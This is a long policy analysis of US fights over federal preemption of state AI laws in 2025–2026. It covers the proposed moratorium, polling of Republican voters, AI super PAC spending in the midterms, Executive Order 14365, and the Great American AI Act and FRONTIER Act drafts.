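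States would have lost their AI-specific rules, such as requirements to tell users they are talking to a machine, assess a system for bias before using it on job applicants, or keep advertisements out of a therapy chatbot. The Markup, citing Stanford researchers, counts 131 AI regulations enacted in 43 states since 2016. Twenty of California's laws were at risk. Losing these rules would have mattered even if every general law had stayed in force, because many AI-specific rules apply before anyone is hurt, while general laws mostly offer a remedy afterwards.

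"Amnesty" fairly describes what the House bill did to AI-specific duties, since it put no federal duties in their place. James Steyer, who runs the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media and is not a populist, made the same objection in the group's *New Poll Reveals Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban*. The word is misleading if it suggests that AI companies would have been exempt from all laws. It also fits the Senate version less well, because a state could have kept enforcing its rules if it gave up federal money.

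### Would a pause have pushed Congress to act?

Supporters reply that a pause would be temporary and federal rules would follow. Americans for Prosperity's *Urging Federal Preemption of Certain State Laws and Regulations* (2026), a letter from a coalition of free-market groups, asks Congress for "a limited period of federal preemption" of AI-specific state laws while it develops a national framework. On this view, an expiry date gives Congress a deadline, and state laws passed in the meantime only make a national agreement harder.

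Congress has a poor record of passing laws on similar questions. In 2022 a House committee approved a national privacy bill by 53 votes to 2, but the bill never reached the floor, partly because Californians objected that it would displace their state's stronger law. The main federal law on children's online privacy dates from 1998. The Senate passed Blackburn's Kids Online Safety Act 91–3 in July 2024, but the House didn't vote on it before that Congress ended.

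Congress has done more than Blackburn's contrast with the states might suggest. The Take It Down Act, which Trump signed in May 2025, made it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones, and required platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a request. But that law dealt with one narrow abuse, and Congress passed it without first suspending state laws.

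The privacy bill is the best evidence for supporters of a pause, because California already had a law to defend and a pause might have kept that obstacle from arising. But a ten-year pause would have put very little pressure on Congress to pass a federal law. Companies that dislike a patchwork of state laws are among the strongest advocates of a federal law, and the pause would have removed much of their reason to ask for one. House members would have faced five elections before the deadline. Congress could also have extended the pause, as it kept extending the Internet Tax Freedom Act, Thierer's favourite precedent, until it made the ban on new taxes permanent in 2016. A pause of a year or two, tied to a specific bill, might have put pressure on Congress.

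### What Republican voters tell pollsters

Tim Estes, founder of a company that makes AI products for children, told Mitchell that "80% plus" of Trump's base disagrees with the people who want to accelerate AI. In polls on preemption, voters' opinions are less one-sided and less settled, and their answers depend heavily on the question.

Echelon Insights surveyed 1,022 respondents for Common Sense Media in May 2025. Republicans opposed the House provision by 50 percent to 31, according to *New poll finds widespread bipartisan support among Americans for commonsense AI laws* (2025). When the same survey asked about protecting children, 68 percent of Republicans opposed a ban on state laws.

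Other polls come from both sides and from organisations with no obvious stake. The Institute for Family Studies commissioned YouGov for its June 2025 survey and for another that November, reported in its *Poll*. Morning Consult asked voters to choose between national and state policies in the *National Tracking Poll* (2025), conducted for TechNet, the technology industry's trade group. The University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center, in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), and Politico both asked which level of government should regulate AI.

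| Sponsor and date | Sample | Question | Republican answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Institute for Family Studies, June 2025 | 763 people who voted in 2024 | Support or oppose Congress blocking states from regulating AI for ten years | Trump voters opposed by more than 20 points |
| Institute for Family Studies, November 2025 | Not stated | Support or oppose blocking states through a military spending bill | Trump voters: 25% support, 43% oppose, 32% unsure |
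| TechNet, November 2025 | 1,978 registered voters | Prefer a single national policy or "50 individual states mandating their own" | No party figures; all voters: 71% national, 29% states |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, February–March 2026 | 1,330 adults, including 510 Republicans | Should the federal government or state governments take the lead? | 47% federal, 15% states, 37% unsure |
| Politico, May 2026 | Not stated | Who should set the regulations on AI? | Trump voters: 59% federal, 24% states |

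Trump voters dislike the idea of Congress blocking states from regulating AI, but they choose the federal government over the states by a wide margin when pollsters ask which should regulate it. These answers are compatible because a voter can want federal rules and still object to losing state rules before the federal ones exist, which is roughly Blackburn's position. The pollsters did not ask about the bargain that Congress would have to strike, in which states give up specific powers in return for specific federal duties.

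A poll's format also affects its results. TechNet gave no "not sure" option and asked its question twice. Support for a national policy rose from 71 to 75 percent after respondents read statements about start-ups, China and conflicting state laws. Fox News offered more choices in December 2025 and found voters of all parties split between the industry (28 percent), state governments (26 percent) and Congress (24 percent). About a third of Republicans are unsure in some polls, so small changes in wording can change many answers.

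Republican support for regulation in general is clearer. In Annenberg's summer 2026 survey, 58 percent of Republicans said the government had done too little to regulate AI and 9 percent said it had done too much. In Americans for Responsible Innovation's *National Tracking Poll* (2026), which surveyed 750 Republican voters in May, 77 percent favoured letting the federal government test advanced AI for national security risks before release. Respondents were told that Trump was considering the plan, which probably raised support. In the same survey, 71 percent preferred mandatory testing to voluntary testing or none, according to The Hill's *Majority of Republicans support mandatory AI testing* (2026).

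Politico's poll suggests that Bannon's views on AI don't represent Trump's base as a whole. Among Trump voters who don't identify with MAGA, 54 percent put safety and regulation first even if China develops AI faster. MAGA voters split evenly between safety and speed, at 42 percent each. They were also less likely than other Trump voters to expect AI to destroy more jobs than it creates. Trump's enthusiasm for AI may explain some of this. Axios (2026) reported a Harris poll in which 44 percent of Republicans had become more positive about AI over the past year, compared with 35 percent of Democrats.

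### Campaign money in 2026

The Institute for Family Studies' *Trump Voters in Red States Oppose AI Accelerationism* predicts that Republicans who promote rapid AI development will lose votes for it. The November 2026 midterms were a chance to test that prediction. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that AI super PACs, which can spend without limit if they don't coordinate with candidates, spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats.

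Most of the money came from two networks. Leading the Future wants light regulation and national rules that override state laws. Andreessen and Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife are also among its largest donors. Public First wants stronger safeguards and gets significant backing from Anthropic. Sledge (2026) reports in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Anthropic barred an associated nonprofit from spending the company's donations on elections, though its chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million of his own money to the super PAC network. Both networks support candidates from both parties.

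They spent $50.7 million in the primaries. By Sledge's count, $21.3 million of that went to one Democratic primary in New York, where Alex Bores, a state legislator who co-wrote the state's frontier AI law, was running. Stan later reported slightly higher figures, with Leading the Future spending more than $8.1 million against Bores and Public First spending about $15 million for him. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety.

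Leading the Future spent more on Darline Graham, the Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, than on any other candidate in a close general election. AI committees spent between $4.1 million and $4.8 million on her, depending on the count, and she lost to a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline". Most Republicans in close races lost, regardless of which AI network had backed them. Sam Altman had already said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

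These results are weak evidence about preemption. Leading the Future spent most of its general-election money on safe seats, which its candidates would have won anyway. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) shows how much safe seats can inflate a committee's record. The main cryptocurrency network advertised a success rate of about 92 percent but won only 10 of 18 competitive races. The defeats are equally hard to interpret, because Republicans lost many close races that year and voters were angry about data centers. Susan Collins, who had signed on to Blackburn's amendment in 2025, also lost her seat, despite $810,000 from a conservative AI group.

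Republican primaries would be a better test of Republican voters, but the networks' most expensive contest was among Democrats. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) lists results for one Republican backed by each side. Laurie Buckhout of North Carolina had $509,000 in primary support from Leading the Future, and Rhett Marques of Alabama had $960,000 from Public First. Both won their primaries and lost in November.

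### From state laws to federal approval

In 2025 the populists had asked the federal government to leave the states alone, but by May 2026 many of them wanted it to decide which AI models companies could release. More than 60 Trump allies, including Bannon and the conservative activists Amy Kremer and Brendan Steinhauser, signed a letter asking the president to require testing and government approval of potentially dangerous frontier models before deployment. Axios' *Scoop* reports that Humans First, a conservative group, organised the letter. The signers compared AI to nuclear systems and aviation, and warned that the most powerful models could help people design bioweapons or break into critical infrastructure.

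State laws on chatbots and deepfakes can't do much about a model that helps someone build a weapon, because a single release can create a danger that crosses state lines. The populists could therefore want federal approval for the most powerful models and state laws for everything else without contradicting themselves. But the White House did not want to go as far as requiring approval, and even officials who supported testing had backed away from giving the government a veto.

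Federal approval could also weaken the state laws that the populists had defended. Once the federal government has cleared a model as safe, its developer can argue that no state should overrule that judgment. Congress wrote such a rule for medical devices, and the Supreme Court held in *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) that federal approval of a high-risk device blocks many state lawsuits over its safety. An AI approval law would need to protect state law explicitly to avoid the same result.

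Allen had predicted in January that AI would bring left and right together, perhaps in a partnership between Bernie Sanders, the progressive senator from Vermont, and Blackburn or DeSantis. Sanders instead joined Bannon at the Pro-Human Assembly in Washington on September 15, 2026, to press Congress to act faster (Javaid, 2026, *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon share a stage*). Both said that AI was dangerous if left unchecked and that Washington was moving too slowly (Barrett, 2026, *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon find rare common ground*). They had not agreed on a law, and *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon call for curbs on AI* (Javaid and Huo, 2026) described their policy proposals as far apart.

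## Attempts at preemption after the vote

### The defence bill

Supporters next tried to use the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual military policy bill that Congress treats as certain to pass. By November 20, 2025, Sacks and House Majority Leader Steve Scalise were leading a drive to add preemption to it, with emerging rules in New York and California in mind, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Seeks to Halt State AI Rules Vilified by Tech Industry* (2025). In a Truth Social post quoted in The Washington Stand's *AI Regulation Moratorium Fails to Pass Senate NDAA* (2025), Trump called for "one Federal Standard instead of a patchwork". The provision never entered the bill, so it is hard to say exactly which state laws it would have displaced or what federal duties would have come with it.

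Unlike the budget bill, the NDAA was open to a filibuster, so preemption now needed Democratic votes. Broadband Breakfast's *Scalise* (2025) reported that Democrats were "fiercely opposed", and so were several Republican lawmakers and governors. *Congress Again Drops Bid to Block State AI Laws*, by the law firm Fisher Phillips, describes a last-minute push by Sacks. On December 2, Scalise told reporters that the defence bill "wasn't the best place" for the measure but that Republicans were looking at other places, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress* (2025).

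The Washington Stand, a conservative Christian outlet, credited the defeat to a coalition of Republicans. In *AI Law Preemption Dropped from NDAA*, written for Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), MacKenzie credited parents, unions, faith leaders and state lawmakers of both parties. Each account favours the writer's own allies. Republican dissent did matter out of proportion to the number of dissenters, because Scalise could hardly ask Democrats for votes that his own party wouldn't supply.

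### Executive Order 14365

Nine days later, on December 11, Trump signed the executive order *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). It calls for a "minimally burdensome national standard" and directs federal officials to work against state AI laws until Congress writes that standard.

Section 3 required the attorney general to create, within 30 days, an AI Litigation Task Force whose sole job was to challenge state AI laws. Section 4 gave the Commerce Department 90 days to publish a list of "onerous" state laws. The list had to include any law that makes models alter their "truthful outputs" or that may force companies to make unconstitutional disclosures.

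Section 5 used federal money as leverage. As far as federal law allowed, states on the list would become ineligible for BEAD's non-deployment funds, the broadband money that doesn't pay for building networks. Other agencies had to consider similar conditions on their discretionary grants. A state that already had an offending law could still receive such a grant if it signed a binding agreement not to enforce the law during the grant period. Cruz had tried a similar exchange in the Senate moratorium, but an act of Congress would have authorized his version.

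Two further sections relied on independent agencies. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) was to consider a federal disclosure standard that would preempt conflicting state laws. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, was to explain when a state law on AI outputs conflicts with the federal ban on deception. The theory is that if a state requires a company to alter its model's true answers, it is requiring the company to deceive its customers.

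Under Section 8, two White House advisers, then Sacks and Kratsios, were to recommend a federal bill. They could not propose preempting otherwise lawful state rules on child safety, most aspects of data centers, or a state's own purchase and use of AI. Those exemptions apply only to the recommendation, so the order does not stop the task force from suing over a child-safety law or the Commerce Department from listing one.

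The order can't void a state law by itself. The Constitution's Supremacy Clause places the Constitution, federal statutes and treaties above state law, and a president's instructions to his own officials are none of these. Agencies can preempt state law through regulations, but only with authority from Congress. It is doubtful that Congress gave the FCC, which regulates communications, that power over AI models. An FTC policy statement sets out the agency's view but doesn't bind courts. Grant conditions also need a basis in the statute that provides the money. The task force has to persuade a judge that each state law it challenges is invalid.

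AI Law Wiki's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* calls the order the most consequential of Trump's AI orders for relations between Washington and the states. The order has achieved little in court so far. The Justice Department set up the task force in January 2026. No court has yet ruled on the department's equal protection claim against Colorado, which does not rely on either of the two legal theories the order names (interstate commerce and conflict with existing federal regulations).

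The White House also pressured Republican states directly. In February 2026 it told Utah legislators that it opposed a bill by Doug Fiefia, a Republican, and that the bill could not be fixed. The bill would have required frontier developers to publish plans for public safety and for protecting children. In Florida, DeSantis's AI "bill of rights" passed the state Senate but stalled in the House, where leaders preferred to leave AI regulation to the federal government. Neither bill became law, but many bills fail in short state sessions, so this doesn't prove that the pressure worked. The White House opposed the Utah bill even though it was partly about protecting children, which shows how little the child-safety exemption promised.

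### The White House's terms and Blackburn's

On March 20, 2026, the White House published recommendations that Congress bar states from regulating AI development and from penalising developers for what other people do with their models. States would keep general laws against fraud and laws protecting children. In return, the White House proposed federal child-safety measures, such as tools for parents, but it advised against creating a new AI regulator. The recommendations did not include bill text and offered almost nothing to people worried about the most powerful models.

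In June the White House held talks with Blackburn on pairing preemption with child-safety law, which was close to the bargain she had wanted since 2025. The talks had not produced a law by December. They also left out frontier safety, on which two House members had meanwhile worked out a separate bargain.

### The Great American AI Act

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who had supported the 2025 moratorium, spent months looking for a Democrat to join him on a preemption bill before Lori Trahan of Massachusetts agreed. According to *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026), Trahan wrote that she was moved by the hacking ability of Mythos, a model Anthropic had announced in April. On June 4, Obernolte and Trahan released a 269-page discussion draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. *Lawmakers Introduce Draft of Bill Preempting Some State AI Regulations* (Mitchell,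 2026) presents it as an answer to the White House's request for a federal standard.

The draft offered far more in return for preemption than the moratorium had. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to publish a safety framework and hire licensed outside auditors. Developers would have to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives were at immediate risk. Violations could cost up to $1 million a day. The sponsors' *Section-by-Section Summary*, from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, also lists whistleblower protections and $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029 for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body.

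Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* traces the draft's main duties to California's frontier law, SB 53, and its counterparts in New York and Illinois. Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, argues that federal versions of these duties would still be stronger because a federal agency could set minimum standards. xAI complies with SB 53 by publishing a framework he calls "barebones", and California has no realistic way to demand a better one. Illinois's law gives no agency explicit power to write detailed rules for its audits, so auditors paid by the companies they audit would compete by being lenient.

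In exchange, the draft would impose a three-year ban on state laws "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. States could keep general laws and laws on using or deploying AI. According to a document from Trahan's office, described in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized". California would also lose its law on disclosing training data and part of its law on watermarks. State attorneys general could enforce the new federal standards.

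Lawyers disagreed about what else the ban would reach. *US Federal*, a summary by the law firm DLA Piper, says state laws on companion bots would be unaffected. Bullock is less sure, because the draft defined "development" to include training, fine-tuning and deciding before release whether a model meets safety thresholds. He expects courts to consider what a state law does in practice, whatever its wording. He cites *National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012), which concerned a California ban on selling meat from pigs that slaughterhouses handled inhumanely. The Supreme Court struck down the ban because in practice it regulated how slaughterhouses operated, and federal law reserved that power to the federal government.

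The draft would not displace a state law requiring chatbots to tell minors that they aren't human, because a company can comply by adding a line of text to its app, which makes the rule one on deployment. A court might treat a ban on chatbots encouraging minors to harm themselves as a rule on development, because the company may have to retrain its model to comply. A filter added after release might be enough, though, which would help the state's case. Bullock therefore considers the status of many chatbot laws uncertain, including one in Idaho. He is more confident that the draft would displace the narrower law Colorado had just passed and Texas's AI law, which prohibits developing AI intended to produce child sexual abuse material.

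He called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier safety but thought its preemption made it harmful on balance. He worried most about laws that states hadn't yet written. If AI became more dangerous between 2027 and 2029, states could not respond, and Congress might never return to the subject. Supporters can answer that three years is much shorter than the ten years in the House moratorium, and that the states would get their power back automatically.

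The draft displeased both sides. ARI's president, Brad Carson, told Roll Call that it turned a floor into "a federal ceiling". Brendan Steinhauser, who had signed the populists' May letter, welcomed its attention to catastrophic risks but said it didn't justify preempting the states. The White House had been sceptical of any strict requirements on companies, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026). The draft also contained no substantial child-safety measures, which gave those aligned with Blackburn more reason to fear preemption than to accept it.

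On June 12, eight days after the proposal's release, the administration used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5, which in practice forced the company to withdraw the model from the public. The episode strengthened the case for legislation more than the sponsors' own arguments had. Bullock thought it showed that the government would restrict frontier models whether or not Congress had set a procedure for doing so.

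### The FRONTIER Act

Obernolte and Trahan rewrote the frontier provisions as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, and introduced it on July 23 with two more Republicans and two more Democrats. The sponsors described the bill as a single national standard (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026).

*The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) says the new preemption clause barred states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers concerning disclosures about catastrophic risk, outside audits of how developers manage it, or incident reports. The bill expressly protected state laws on harms to minors, including those on sexual content, self-harm and age checks, so it removed the doubt about retraining that chatbot laws had faced in June. States could also regulate businesses that use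 AI, as long as their rules didn't impose duties on developers concerning training, testing or release.

SB 53 would have lost its central duties. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office (2026) names it, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as the clause's targets. California could argue from the word "new" that laws already in force should survive, but the summary would weaken that argument. SB 53 would probably have kept its whistleblower protections, which aren't among the three subjects. The clause was much narrower than June's, but it had no expiry date, so anything the states lost under it would have been lost permanently.

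The federal duties would grow with the size of the developer. The heaviest would fall on companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years, which would need a licensed verifier to assess their safety measures continuously. The commerce secretary could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, at first for up to 45 days and then through renewable 90-day orders. This procedure would also protect developers, because it would become the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model on those grounds. That would rule out another improvised withdrawal like June's if the government gave the same reason.

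The rewrite won over Public Knowledge, a consumer advocacy group that had objected to the June preemption, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026) was less supportive. AVERI, an institute that works on AI auditing, praised the bill in a statement collected by Capitol Releases but asked that state laws stay in force until their federal replacements were ready. Its concern was justified, because the preemption clause had no delayed start, while the Commerce Department would have 180 days to write the main rules and the largest developers would have up to a year after the first verifier was licensed to hire a verifier. If the bill had become law on January 1, 2027 and officials had used all their time, the hiring deadline would have fallen in mid-2028, after Illinois's own audits were due to begin.

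LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the bill was referred to two House committees the day it was introduced. Eleven AI bills cleared committee that summer, but none had reached the House floor by September 17, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). In October, Brett Guthrie, whose committee had written the 2025 moratorium, partly endorsed the FRONTIER Act. Many Democrats rejected the act because of preemption, and their leaders resented Trahan for bypassing them in negotiations, according to Hashim and Irwin's *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (2026).

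### The Senate draft and the midterms

In September, reports emerged of a Senate draft by John Thune, the Republican majority leader, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. Trump was resisting regulation, and in October Hashim and Irwin judged that a deal on the bill was far off. Some Democrats began to publish alternatives because they feared that Republicans would pass their own bill in the weeks between the election and the new Congress. Cantwell, in line to chair the Senate Commerce Committee, proposed "constant oversight" of frontier models and left preemption out.

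Adam Thierer, whose 2024 paper had started the campaign for a moratorium, called that a dead end. He wrote that there would be no compromise or effective national framework "unless she is willing to get serious about preemption" of state rules on frontier models. This was a narrower demand than he had made in 2024.

Democrats then won at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, and 56 Senate seats to 44, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Later that month, Trahan released a revised FRONTIER Act that would make federal law a floor (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, *Policy can still work on short timelines*, 2026). Obernolte was still talking to her but had not put his name to the bill.

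California had meanwhile proposed emergency shutdowns and independent monitors inside AI laboratories. Bullock had wanted states to remain free to pass later laws of this kind. The July bill would probably have blocked the monitors as a form of outside audit. Shutdown powers were not among the bill's three subjects, so courts would have had to decide whether they conflicted with the federal procedure. The November version would let California go further than the federal government on both monitors and shutdowns.

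The table compares the fate of SB 53 with that of a state rule that bars chatbots from encouraging minors to harm themselves. SB 53 wasn't yet law when the House passed its moratorium, but the moratorium also covered future laws.

| Measure | California's SB 53 | Child-safety rule for chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| House moratorium, 2025 | Unenforceable for ten years | Unenforceable for ten years, unless it carried criminal penalties |
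| Executive Order 14365 | In force, but open to lawsuits and funding pressure | The same; the exemption covers only the proposed federal bill |
| Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | Displaced for three years by similar federal duties | Uncertain if compliance requires retraining |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Main duties displaced, with no expiry date | Expressly protected |
| FRONTIER Act, revised November 2026 | In force above a federal floor | In force |

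As of December 4, none of the three leading frontier AI bills would override stronger state laws. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) called this "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable". All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The revised FRONTIER Act was the least prescriptive and would set no binding federal safety standards. The MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff of California, would require approval before an advanced model's release. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for certain harms their models cause autonomously. It could also limit how fast a developer's models gain capabilities, but most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months.

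By then the Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force on AI risks, had given frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors. Hashim and colleagues thought the MONITOR Act would in effect write the administration's existing approach into law. Companies therefore faced growing federal oversight without the relief from state law that was supposed to come with it.

Thierer's objection is harder to dismiss in the new Congress than the three bills suggest. With 56 senators, Democrats need four Republicans to overcome a filibuster. If Trump vetoed a bill, they would need two-thirds of each chamber to override him, which is 11 more votes than they have in the Senate and about 31 more in the House. Republicans can ask for preemption in exchange for those votes, although Celeste Maloy, a Republican from Utah, backed the SAFE AI draft without it. Democrats also have less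 need to accept that trade than Thierer implies, because SB 53 and the other state laws stay in force if no bill passes.
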